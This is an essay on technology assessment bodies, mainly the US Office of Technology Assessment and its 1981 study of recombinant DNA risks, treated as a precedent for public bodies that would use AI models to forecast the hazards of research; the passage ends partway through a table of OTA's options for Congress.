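# Technology assessment offices as precedents for AI-based forecasting of research hazards

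## What technology assessment is and why it bears on AI forecasts of dangerous research

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, meant to inform public decisions. The US Congress authorised an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The German and Danish parliaments set up similar bodies, and research funders later built such studies into programmes on genetics and nanotechnology. All of them tried to inform people in power about effects that had not yet occurred. A public body that used AI models to forecast the dangers of a line of research would be attempting much the same job, and the older offices provide some fifty years of evidence on how legislatures and funders treat such work.

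Definitions of technology assessment vary, but OTA's founding law is a reasonable starting point. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the office the basic function of providing Congress with "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. Its staff were to identify impacts, trace cause and effect where possible, look for other ways of reaching the same goal, compare the impacts of those alternatives, and identify where more research was needed. Congress would use the findings as "one factor" in its decisions, particularly where the federal government might support, manage or regulate a technology.

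The word "beneficial" mattered because critics suspected that assessment would mean "technology arrestment". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the National Academy of Engineering began its own study in the late 1960s with a similar worry, but gave up that worry after trial assessments involving nearly 50 people. *The Genie in the Bottle*, a comment on the new law in the magazine *Resources*, said that assessment could be a throttle as well as a brake.

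Technology assessment is easily confused with prediction, safety regulation and peer review. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who championed the idea and became OTA's first director, described it as a method for "previewing potential effects" (reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter, 1974), but in 1967 he had also written that it "is not technological forecasting". A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, and an assessor uses such estimates to compare the options open to a decision-maker, who then makes the choice. A safety regulator can forbid things, whereas OTA could demand information from federal agencies but its product was a report. Peer reviewers judge whether research is sound, but a sound experiment can still be dangerous.

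At a House hearing in 1970, an academic critic called technology assessment "conceptually impossible", arguing that societies are too complex for anyone to trace a technology's effects even in hindsight, and proposed leaving the matter to markets. This argument is a reason to doubt any promise of a complete account, but it has less force against Daddario's narrower aim of concentrating on consequences that analysts could predict with a useful degree of probability. Markets also protect poorly against harms to people outside the transaction, and *Resources* noted that screening for bad consequences often costs too much for anyone but government.

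### Research hazards

A research hazard is serious harm that could follow from carrying out research or publishing its results. The harm can come from the experiment itself, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. It can come from published knowledge, as when a stranger follows the method in a paper. Or it can come from later applications, when a product reaches wide use years after the research. The laboratory and its funder can stop an experiment, authors and editors can hold back a method, and legislators can regulate a product. The Act of 1972 refers to "applications", so the mandate of the classic offices mainly covered these later effects. The offices also tended to start late. In a survey described by a speaker to American lawyers in 1975, nine out of ten assessments began with a problem that somebody had already noticed, and only one in ten with a new technology.

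Designers of AI research tools have begun to separate these routes in software. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that do science, checks experimental plans for hazardous reagents, unsafe settings and misuse of equipment. When the agent drafts a paper, a separate check looks for synthesis routes, exploit code and sensitive data that would help a reader do harm. The system carries warnings forward from earlier stages, so it examines the paper more closely if the experiment looked suspicious. Published knowledge is difficult to handle because the same findings can serve good and bad ends. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of gene-therapy knowledge, which someone could use to engineer pathogens.

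*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes an AI method for finding coherent research ideas that a field is unlikely to reach on its own, and acknowledges that the method cannot tell an overlooked idea from one that researchers avoid for safety reasons. Searching for research hazards can itself create a hazard, because a public list of the most dangerous unperformed experiments would help people who want to cause harm. Congress faced a milder version of this problem in 1972, when it allowed OTA's governing board to withhold some studies from the public.

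### The AI-based assessor and existing proposals

An AI-based assessor would be a public body in which AI models do most of the forecasting of research hazards. Suppose a university asks a national funder to pay for modifying a family of viruses so that they carry genes into human tissue more efficiently. The assessor's models receive the proposal, the laboratory's safety record, the related literature and reports of past accidents. They might estimate a 2 per cent chance that, if the team does the work as planned and publishes the full method, somebody outside the team will use it to cause a serious outbreak within five years. If the team withholds the detailed protocol, the estimate might fall to 0.5 per cent. The forecast includes the reasons for these estimates and the points on which the models' answers differed. It goes to the funder's committee and the biosafety regulator, and perhaps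 to a legislative committee. They could approve the project, attach conditions, ask for a safer method, commission a study by human experts, or ignore the forecast.

The closest published proposal covers only one field of research, AI itself. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI laboratory. The models would produce a dashboard of probabilities for events such as a biological disaster, at horizons from one month to a year. The scheme would regulate as well as advise, because a high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the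 threshold for later work. Each forecast must specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the population covered, and the causal part that the AI model has to have played. In the worked example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and the outcome is an AI-assisted incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

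Other proposals would assess risk closer to the funding decision. In *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), the Institute for Progress advised the US defence department's advanced research agency to have human forecasters estimate, at the proposal stage, how likely an adversary was to misuse, steal or copy a technology, and how bad the result would be. It warned against relying on programme managers alone, because they may feel pressure to play down the risks of projects they champion.

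The research group Forethought, in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), argued for speeding up the development of AI tools that forecast new technologies and their strategic implications. Its later *Design sketches* (2026) describes software that turns a vague question into several precise ones, looks up how often comparable events have happened, and returns probabilities, along with a companion tool that simulates a scenario hundreds of times. *Artificial Canaries* proposes combining forecasts of AI progress with participatory technology assessment, which involves the wider public. *Agentic Economies* suggests a more modest use, in which AI gives low-risk, templated studies a preliminary ethics check as AI-written proposals multiply.

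*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a serious objection to the probabilities in forecasts of human extinction. How far the objection extends to research hazards probably depends on the hazard, since forecasters can count past laboratory accidents but have no such history for engineered pandemics. Forethought acknowledges this limit in its own tools, noting that past frequencies help least on some of the questions that matter most.

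### The Collingridge dilemma

Even good forecasts might come too late to matter. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still change a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018): "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) find the dilemma most apparent in AI, whose risks are hard to forecast until companies deploy systems at scale.

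AI forecasting is meant to address the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the shortage of knowledge early in a technology's development. Collingridge devoted much of his own work to other remedies, which include choosing technologies whose errors people can correct, keeping several options open, and avoiding dependence on a few large, specialised installations. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. On Collingridge's view, a society needs less foresight if it can easily undo its mistakes.

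That advice suits power stations better than publications. A funder can halt an experiment halfway, and a government can withdraw a product at some expense, but nobody can take back a method once others have read it. Easy control of a publication hazard ends on the day of publication, so the case for early forecasts is stronger than it was for the technologies Collingridge discussed, and there is less room to learn from error.

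Anticipatory governance is one response. It builds foresight, public engagement and social research into a research programme while the work is under way, so that people can change direction before their positions become fixed. Ojanen and colleagues describe its aim as building institutions that can steer technology while intervention still works, without claiming to predict the future with certainty.

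### Three tests of advice

An early and accurate forecast can still go unread. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how scientific information reaches decision-makers in cases that included water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. They found that the information must be salient, credible and legitimate at once. It is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces, at the time the user faces it; a farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much. It is credible if the user finds it technically sound, and legitimate if the user thinks the process behind it was fair and took account of the right people's interests.

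Different audiences make these judgments separately, so scientists may accept a report that legislators reject. Falling short on one is enough to make the advice ineffective. The Global Biodiversity Assessment answered questions that didn't much interest its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. The UN's climate panel took great care over credibility in its early years, but participants from developing countries still objected that too few of their scientists were involved.

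The qualities also conflict with one another. A study that legislators help to frame is more likely to answer their question, but also more likely to look political. Scientists who work in private may protect their credibility but lose touch with the decisions people need to make. Bringing in more groups can make the process fairer but shift the study away from the original client's problem. In a 2003 paper, the Harvard group concluded that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others". Erica Goldman quotes this line in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), and argues that OTA achieved credibility and legitimacy but never salience, because too few members of Congress used it.

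Abaluck's design has the same trade-off. To protect trade secrets, the forecasting models would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, with their reasoning kept in records that only the regulator could read. Better access to the laboratories should make the forecasts more credible to officials, but everyone else, including the companies facing a pause, would have to accept the probabilities without seeing the reasoning behind them.

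### Use, and the warning that worked

Advice can change a decision, as when a committee rewrites a bill after reading a report. It can also change how people think, so that years later legislators treat as a safety question something they once saw as industrial policy. CRS credits OTA with both, writing that its assessments helped to shape laws and public debate on energy, health care and national security. Changed thinking leaves much less of a written record than a changed bill, so a count of amended laws will understate what an office did, while an office under threat can claim almost any amount of influence on thinking without being contradicted.

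Heeding a warning also removes the evidence that would show whether it was right. A forecast in Abaluck's form, for example, might be conditional on a company releasing a model without certain safeguards. If the company adds them, the condition is never met and nobody can score the forecast. The people who paid for the precaution know what it cost, but the people it may have saved don't know that it helped them. Cash and colleagues observe that credibility can grow as users look back and ask "did the scientists get it right?", but users can't answer that question about a warning that was heeded.

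Ignored warnings are only a little more informative when the harm is rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a grave accident in a research programme at 5 per cent and a rival puts it at 0.1 per cent. The programme goes ahead without such an accident. That outcome had a probability of 0.95 if the higher figure was right and 0.999 if the lower one was, so it favours the lower figure by a ratio of about 1.05. Fourteen independent programmes of the same kind would all have to avoid a grave accident to favour the lower figure by two to one.

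As a partial remedy, Abaluck and the Institute for Progress both suggest testing forecasters on smaller events that happen often enough to check the forecasts. It is unclear whether skill at forecasting minor security incidents carries over to catastrophes.

The absence of disaster is therefore poor evidence for or against an assessment office. It is more useful to know who requested a piece of work, who paid for it, when it arrived relative to the decision, and what happened afterward to both the decision and the office. Who made the request shows whether anyone with power wanted an answer. Payment needs separate attention because a legislature usually creates an agency by one law and funds it by another, the yearly appropriation. Congress closed OTA by ending its funding and never repealed the Act of 1972.

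## How the US Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the early 1960s Congress had few scientific advisers of its own, though it approved a fast-growing research budget. Members relied for advice on the executive agencies that proposed the programmes and on scientists who hoped to work on them. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees often took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's history of OTA. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, told a hearing that year that members had to take a great deal on faith.

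Bartlett proposed a congressional science office, but his bill never reached the Senate floor. Emilio Daddario's House subcommittee took up the problem, and in 1964 its staff still thought Congress could manage by making better use of the National Academy of Sciences and adding technical people to committee staffs. Daddario's growing concern about the environment then led him to technology assessment, and his 1970 bill combined it with the earlier aim of giving Congress scientific advice. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) concludes that the wish for advice independent of the executive branch did more to create OTA than the wish to control technology. The sponsors' speeches support this. Once critics called assessment a disguised form of regulation, the sponsors talked less about managing technology and more about informing Congress. In the House debate of February 1972,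 Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told colleagues that they were "outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts.

Daddario described the practical problem to *Business Week* that spring, using the fight over a supersonic airliner as an example. Congress had no source that both sides had reason to believe. Opponents warned that the aircraft's exhaust could upset the atmosphere and cause skin cancer, but the warning lost much of its credibility because it came from environmental groups. Forecasts that the aircraft would help the balance of payments also had little effect, because they came from its advocates in the administration. The Office of Technology Assessment's staff later included the article in *The OTA Legacy*, the archive they compiled when the office closed.

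### A design that kept Congress in control

Daddario's 1970 bill would have given members of the public seven of the thirteen seats on the office's board, and members of Congress only four. New drafts cut the public seats to six of fourteen and then to four of eleven, according to a later study by the Congressional Research Service. In 1972 Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, argued that an office separate from Congress might end up working against congressional committees. His amendment reserved the whole board for members of Congress and removed the office's powers to issue subpoenas and to start its own studies. The final Act restored both powers in a limited form.

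In that Act, Congress placed OTA under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. OTA's director sat on the Board but had no vote. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The Board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and federal agencies had to supply information when OTA asked for it.

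The Board appointed the director for six years, the length of three Congresses, but could dismiss the director at any time. It also chose ten members of the public for an advisory council, where they served with the director of CRS and the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The council reviewed OTA's work only when the Board asked it to.

The rule on who could request a study shaped the office more than any other. The chair of any congressional committee could request one, either on their own behalf or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The Board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the Board. Ordinary members of Congress could not, which protected a small staff from hundreds of separate demands but left most members with little direct contact with the office.

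Kunkle concludes that such tight control made OTA an information service that answered requests, and weakened its role as an independent early-warning system. Peter Blair, an OTA assistant director, told a conference in 1994 that committees almost totally determined what the office did. Harold Brown, who chaired OTA's advisory council before he became President Carter's defence secretary, complained in the 1970s that trivial studies were crowding out early warning. The Board responded in July 1977 by reserving about a quarter of its assessment funds for long-term subjects that did not yet concern Congress. Without a similar reserve, an assessor can miss research hazards that no committee chair has thought to ask about.

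### Money, staff and output

Congress gave OTA $2 million in fiscal year 1974 and $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. In 2019 dollars, its funding rose from $8.6 million in 1974 to a peak of $35.1 million in 1992, and was $33.4 million in 1995. Even near the end, OTA accounted for only about 1 per cent of legislative branch spending.

Appropriators also capped the number of permanent employees at 130 for fiscal year 1978, 139 for 1984, and 143 from 1985 until OTA closed. Temporary specialists recruited for particular studies brought the total to about 200 in the 1990s. More than half of the research staff had doctorates.

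The office depended heavily on outsiders. John Gibbons, its longest-serving director, considered this an advantage of being small, because staff constantly had to go elsewhere for information. It is unclear how many outsiders helped. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1981* (1982) puts the number at roughly 2,000 a year, and the closing archive gives nearly 5,000 panellists and workshop participants. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman on the Board, put it at up to 1,500 in some years.

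OTA issued about 750 products in its lifetime. The total includes background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments was much smaller. The difference mattered politically because the Board reviewed full assessments but did not review or approve background papers and technical memoranda. Critics used this lack of review in the 1984 dispute over missile defence.

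### The crisis of 1977 and the recovery

Daddario, OTA's first director, announced his resignation on 18 May 1977. A few days later William Safire, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, wrote that Senator Edward Kennedy, the Board's chairman, had forced Daddario out and meant to replace him with an aide, Ellis Mottur. The journalist Colin Norman traced the charge to Marjorie Holt, the Board's Republican vice chair, in a *Technology Review* article that OTA later reprinted. Holt resigned too, complaining that Kennedy and his allies dominated the Board. Another Republican, Senator Richard Schweiker, left in June, citing lack of time.

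In July, House and Senate negotiators cut about $1.6 million from OTA's budget request, leaving just over $7 million, and ordered the office to reduce its staff from a reported 151 that year to no more than 130. In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978), the acting director, Daniel De Simone, wrote that people lost their jobs and morale fell among the remaining staff, who were working in nine places on Capitol Hill.

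Some of the charges were fair. Norman found that Kennedy's views usually prevailed, and that the majority sided with him in the Board's few votes on major questions. Most of the senators on the Board had their own aides working inside OTA, and other OTA officials complained that this was incompatible with a nonpartisan office. The evidence of a takeover is weaker. Olin Teague, a senior House Democrat, had voted with Holt, so the division did not simply follow party lines. Kennedy had opposed reappointing Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, to the advisory council, one of the quarrels that led Holt to resign. The Board reappointed Bucy in July, soon after she left. In October it offered the directorship to Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware and research manager at du Pont, instead of Mottur. By then, however, the Board had good reason to show that Kennedy did not run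 it.

Peterson arrived in January 1978 and won complete control over hiring. The Board also stopped choosing the staff and advisory panels for individual studies. But Peterson annoyed committees by neglecting their immediate questions in favour of long-term research, and stayed only about a year. Gibbons, a physicist, took over in 1979. He kept control of hiring and paid more attention to what committees needed. Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, credits the recovery to the Board's distance from the work and to Gibbons's efforts to stay out of party fights. Peterson had created most of that distance, so Gibbons inherited an office that was already easier to defend.

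Congress then began to give OTA jobs that suggested it trusted the agency. It required by law that OTA approve a government study of veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam. It also asked OTA to select and oversee the members of a commission on Medicare's payments to hospitals. In an annual report of the Office of Technology Assessment, the chairman of the advisory council took this request as a sign of renewed confidence. Some conservatives never came to trust OTA. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that its studies were often shoddy and always matched Kennedy's views.

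### One study from request to release

By the time of Blair's 1994 talk, a typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000 in direct expenses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993), on the cost of developing a new drug, took longer. Drug companies used high research costs to defend high prices, and Congress wanted a figure from another source. According to the report's foreword, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and its health subcommittee requested the assessment, and a Senate antitrust subcommittee endorsed the request.

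OTA staff usually talked to a committee before the committee made a formal request. They then considered whether OTA had the people to do the study and could provide a useful answer, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director sent a proposal to the Board, which decided whether to go ahead. Work could start quickly after approval. For the study that became OTA's *Identifying Health Technologies That Work*, a Republican senator and a Democratic committee chairman wrote in support, the Board approved the proposal in August 1992, and staff began on 1 October.

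OTA then appointed an advisory panel. For the drug study, the economist Frederick Scherer chaired a panel of people from business, consumer groups and universities. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet counted four members from the drug industry, including Judy Lewent, a Merck vice president who specialised in tracking the cost of research projects. A former president of the industry's trade association also joined. OTA wanted industry members and people with other interests on its panels because they knew the data and would object loudly to a mistake.

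Panels usually met two or three times. Members could suggest sources, conclusions and options, and they checked drafts, but the Office of Technology Assessment explained in a 1976 report that panel members did not decide a study's contents. Staff did not try to get them to agree. Blair reasoned that if a consensus had been available, Congress probably wouldn't have asked for a study.

Contractors analysed data and wrote case studies, and staff turned the results into a draft, which as many as a hundred outside reviewers might read. In the drug study, staff struggled with how to measure investment risk, and the study missed its original target of 1991. The Pink Sheet reported that it would be released on 4 March 1993 at a hearing of the health subcommittee, chaired by Henry Waxman. The committees had waited more than a year longer than planned, but Congress was still arguing about drug prices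 when the study arrived.

The Board had to authorise the release of each full assessment. Members who voted for release were certifying that staff had considered the relevant interests and obtained proper outside review, but they did not have to endorse the conclusions. Blair recalled a member who voted to release a report on the textile industry and issued a press release the next day attacking some of its policy options. Some people thought this hypocritical, but Blair thought it was how the Board should work, because a politician could let a report go out without having to defend it to voters.

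The drug study shows that a balanced panel could challenge the industry's figures but not replace them. BioWorld, an industry news service, reported OTA's findings that drug companies earned returns 2 to 3 per cent higher than industries with similar risks, and that the industry's usual estimate of development costs was too high. Four years later, the campaigner James Love (1997) complained in *Call For More Reliable Costs Data On Clinical Trials* that most people remembered only one number from the study, $359 million. OTA had given this as an upper bound on the cost of a new drug, and companies were using it to justify higher prices. Love also noted that OTA had collected little independent data.

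### Options without recommendations

OTA reports usually set out several policy options with the likely consequences of each, and seldom recommended one. This was OTA's choice, since the Act doesn't ban recommending a single policy, although a 1995 *New York Times* article said the office was prohibited from doing so. The Act also lets the Board make recommendations if a majority agrees. Many of OTA's clients liked the practice. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later explained that members of Congress often want a reliable account of the arguments so that they can make up their own minds, rather than being told what to do.

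George Brown, a California Democrat on the Board, said in 1984 that Congress might need "clear strategic advice" more than a list of possibilities. In 1988 he was still arguing that OTA should at least have the chance to name the best option.

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains this restraint as a survival strategy. Experts in the executive branch serve one president, who has reason to reward advice that supports the administration's programme. OTA served between 30 and 60 committees and subcommittees a year, and their members disagreed with one another but all voted on its funding. Siding with one committee could make an enemy of another, so the division of power in Congress gave OTA's staff a practical reason to stay neutral whatever their private opinions. Bimber tests this argument by comparing OTA with the three other agencies that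 supported Congress, and uses it to challenge the common view that politics inevitably corrupts expert advice.

The events of 1977 fit this explanation well. OTA lost money and staff within months of appearing to be under one senator's control, and it recovered after the Board gave up control of hiring. A weakness in the argument is that Democrats controlled the House until OTA's last year, so the House chairs who could request studies were all Democrats. An office can be neutral among those chairs and still look partisan to the minority. An AI-based assessor that answered to a single minister would have even less of the incentive Bimber describes.

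Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation in technology policy, made a different objection in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center. He argued that OTA sometimes encouraged a misleading belief that policy analysis can be objective. Staff had to make value judgments about which effects to study, whose interests mattered, and which options to list. Readers choosing among those options might not notice how much the staff had already decided.

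OTA's summaries partly support Sclove. In 1981 staff examined small-scale local technologies, such as solar greenhouses and a farmers' market, and concluded that new legislation appeared unnecessary. That conclusion is close to a recommendation, and it depends on how much one thinks the government should do for such projects. Forecasting research hazards raises the same problem, because someone has to decide which harms to count before a model can estimate their probability.

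Sclove's remedy was to involve ordinary citizens, and the Wilson Center report criticised OTA for never developing a way to use their informed views. A former staff member called the charge "outrageous". Nearly 15,000 people took part in an early study of offshore energy, according to *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995). Most public participation, though, came through organised groups with a stake in the subject. Fred Wood, another former staff member, admitted that even this took a lot of time and could fail to achieve a fair balance.

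### Influence on ordinary legislation

Supporters' long lists of OTA's achievements mostly show that the office took part in debates. Houghton linked it to the Clean Air Act and to Superfund, the law on cleaning up toxic waste, and wrote that one climate study helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. He did not identify any provision of those laws that would have been different without OTA.

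The Agent Orange study is a clearer case. In September 1981 OTA judged that the Veterans Administration's draft plan for the study lacked detail, and the Veterans Administration sent it back to its contractor for revision. This account comes from OTA's own annual report, but the Veterans Administration could easily have contradicted it. The law required OTA's approval before the study could go ahead, which gave OTA leverage it did not have over the subjects of its ordinary assessments.

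Norman reported that people credited OTA's quick analyses of the Ford and Carter administrations' energy plans with winning more money for conservation technologies, but he did not say how much money or who credited them. He also thought OTA could claim decisive influence on few issues, although in 1977 the office had been working for less than four years.

The largest claims of money saved come from health care. In 1992 OTA advised that federal and state governments did not need to regulate the technology in special care units for elderly people, and Congress accepted the advice. Supporters put the saving at $14 million, more than half of OTA's annual budget, but it is not clear who made the estimate. Clyde Behney, a senior OTA official, claimed a much larger saving from not funding a medical screening programme with no proven benefit. He said the money could have run the office for 90 years,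 which at the 1995 budget comes to about $1.9 billion. The medical researcher Curt Furberg agreed that the evidence did not justify paying for the screening, which supports OTA's medical judgment but not Behney's estimate of the saving. Even a tenth of that amount would have covered nine years of OTA's costs, provided that Congress would otherwise have paid for the programme.

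## OTA's studies of genetic engineering and biological weapons

Biologists argued through much of the 1970s about whether some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA were too dangerous to do. Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. OTA's 1981 study of the subject is the closest precedent for an official forecast of research hazards, because people feared harm from the research itself and nobody had yet seen any.

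The dispute began in the summer of 1971 over a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus, SV40, could cause cancer in mice and hamsters. It also made human cells in the laboratory behave like cancer cells, though nobody had shown that it caused cancer in people. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), the scientist who proposed the experiment postponed it after months of discussion.

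In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee of prominent researchers in the field called for a temporary worldwide halt to certain experiments, including moving genes for potent toxins into bacteria of other species. The committee had no evidence that any of the experiments would cause harm. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to consider appointing advisers to study the hazards and write rules.

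Researchers from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The organisers wanted to discuss only scientific questions, but the few lawyers they had invited raised ethical ones. In their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the scientists kept the halt in place for some experiments and let most others go ahead with safeguards. These included physical containment, which used laboratory equipment and procedures to make an escape less likely, and biological containment, which used weakened organisms that would probably die outside the laboratory. Experiments with a higher estimated risk required stricter containment.

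NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers at institutions that took NIH money for such work, and NIH could punish a breach by withdrawing funds. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since NIH existed to promote medical research and some of its advisers were doing the research being regulated. In August 1975, 48 biologists had signed a petition complaining that a draft was weaker than the standards scientists accepted at Asilomar. NIH's advisers tightened the draft, and NIH added two non-scientists to the advisory committee during 1976.

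### Decisions made before OTA reported

In 1976, thirty members of the House asked OTA for a study of recombinant DNA. Ordinary members could not commission work from OTA, but a Senate committee and a House health subcommittee wrote in support of a broader study of genetics in industry and farming. By the time OTA published that study in April 1981, after the crisis of 1977 and two changes of director, other bodies had already acted.

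On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard planned to build. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986), Cambridge passed its own law on the research, and two states and four other local governments followed. The Cambridge law added little to NIH's rules, and local scientists adapted to it easily. Biologists elsewhere worried more about facing different rules in every city.

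In 1977, Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers introduced the leading bills to extend controls beyond research funded by NIH. The bills had stalled by the end of the year. In June, NIH had brought infectious disease experts together at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and they concluded that nobody had substantiated the alleged hazards. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills and circulated reassuring findings, some still in draft. The scientists had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the findings were relevant, and Congress had no OTA study to compare them with.

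The health department relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, and NIH did so twice in 1980. By then researchers could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97 per cent needed no federal registration or review. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living micro-organism. So when OTA's report appeared, others had already settled whether the research should go on and under what limits. The report still came in time to address questions about factories, the release of engineered organisms outdoors, and who should have to prove an experiment is safe.

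The delay did help the analysis. A report in 1977 could have influenced the bills, but OTA would have had few of the experiments it later relied on. This is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before its effects are well understood. Congress made its decision early, when little of this evidence was available.

### How OTA assessed the risk

OTA separated two kinds of physical risk. Work with known toxins or disease-causing organisms carried a fairly certain danger that analysts could estimate. The other danger, that scientists might create something harmful by reshuffling genes they thought harmless, was conjectural.

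The chapter on risk set out the original fear as a chain of events. Bacteria carrying a virus that made cells in a dish behave like cancer cells would accidentally get into a person and expose the intestine to the virus, and an epidemic of cancer would follow. OTA then sorted possible outcomes by whether a release was deliberate, whether people had thought the organism safe, and whether they were right. An accidental release of an organism wrongly thought safe was the least likely, because it required both an accident and a misjudgment. Yet the biggest controversy was about organisms that everyone had judged safe but that might prove harmful.

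OTA thought it was not very meaningful to ask how much risk recombinant DNA posed without first naming a harm, such as a specific disease in one person or in a whole population. With no accidents to study, people argued from analogy. Some pointed to the water hyacinth, a Brazilian plant that had choked waterways in the American South. Others replied that an engineered organism with less than 1 per cent new genes was hardly comparable to a species new to a region. OTA did not take a side, and said that no scientific method could settle which analogy to use.

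Once analysts had identified a specific harm, they could estimate the probability of each step towards it and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a bacterium must acquire a hazardous gene, escape, establish itself and then produce something that causes disease. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of harm is 1 in 100 million. Each estimate must take the earlier steps into account because a single mistake can affect several steps. For example, a technician who mistakes a robust strain for a weakened one makes both escape and survival more likely, so multiplying the ordinary failure rates gives an answer that is much too low. The calculation also covers only one route to harm, so a forecaster has to add the other routes, including any that nobody has thought of.

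Several kinds of evidence had lowered concern by 1981. In an experiment designed as a worst case, researchers put a virus that readily causes tumours in hamsters into the standard laboratory bacterium, and the test animals developed no tumours. Most specialists found this convincing, but some argued that the virus might be unusual and wanted others tested. OTA concluded that how many more viruses would be enough depended on a person's perception of risk. Other research had shown that plant and animal genes are built differently from bacterial genes, so bacteria were unlikely to use them by accident. The experts at Falmouth had also found that the laboratory bacterium does not flourish in the human gut, and that known methods of adding harmful traits did not make it dangerous.

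The most persuasive evidence may have been a calculation from a 1980 workshop. Newspapers had raised the possibility that bacteria engineered to make insulin could colonise people and upset their hormones. Scientists at the workshop considered a worst case in which the bacteria escaped, somebody swallowed them, they replaced all the related bacteria in the gut, they devoted 30 per cent of their protein production to insulin, and the body absorbed all of it. The person would gain 0.6 units of insulin a day, roughly 2 per cent more than the 25 to 30 units that a body normally makes. A similar calculation for interferon, a protein that doctors were testing against cancer, was less reassuring. The person would receive about the largest daily dose then in use, and nobody knew the effects of long exposure.

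This approach is useful for research hazards because it doesn't require anyone to guess the probability of an accident. If the worst credible outcome is minor, the probability hardly matters. But the approach works only when people can describe the worst outcome in advance, and the original worry about recombinant DNA was that they couldn't.

OTA acknowledged that nearly all the risk experiments had used one genus of bacterium, and that results might differ for others that industry wanted to use. NIH's committee had recognised in 1974 that it needed a risk assessment programme, but NIH published the details of a formal one only in 1979, after the first large relaxation of its rules. OTA concluded that nobody had demonstrated any harm from genetic engineering, but cautioned that this did not rule harm out. It thought some experiments should remain forbidden, such as those transferring genes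 for known toxins into bacteria. For experiments that were neither clearly hazardous nor clearly harmless, somebody would have to make a political decision about what counted as acceptable proof and who must provide it.

OTA paid much less attention to deliberate misuse. It acknowledged the possibility but thought armies would find biological weapons hard to control and terrorists would lack the skill to build anything worse than what already existed in nature. It also cited the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and wrote that one must assume the signatories had acted in good faith. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and was secretly running a huge weapons programme that used genetic engineering, as President Boris Yeltsin's government began to admit in 1992. OTA's experts knew a lot about bacteria, but assessing misuse also requires intelligence about people who hide what they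 are doing. An AI-based assessor with access only to scientific papers and grant proposals could make the same mistake.

### Options for Congress

OTA judged the guidelines fairly favorably. It considered them flexible and not very burdensome, but worried about their limits. The guidelines did not bind industry, which had promised to comply voluntarily. Patricia King, a lawyer on NIH's advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee was giving companies its approval with no authority over them.

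OTA also described an application to the committee that did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. A committee member happened to know the species, and the committee turned the application down. AI models might be good at catching such omissions, since this depends on connecting a proposal to an obscure fact. By the end of 1980, though, most experiments no longer went to the committee.

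In its *Summary*, OTA listed eight options for Congress. As usual it recommended none of them, but it gave the main argument against most.

| What Congress could do | OTA's main reservation |
|---|---|
| Leave policy to NIH and the regulatory agencies | No uniform response, and agencies might miss commercial risks |
| Make the agencies report on their powers and intentions | They were already studying this, and real cases are easier to judge than hypothetical ones |
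| Monitor all recombinant DNA work for a few years | Paperwork for scientists, companies and government |
| Apply NIH's guidelines to everyone | NIH promotes research and is not a regulator |
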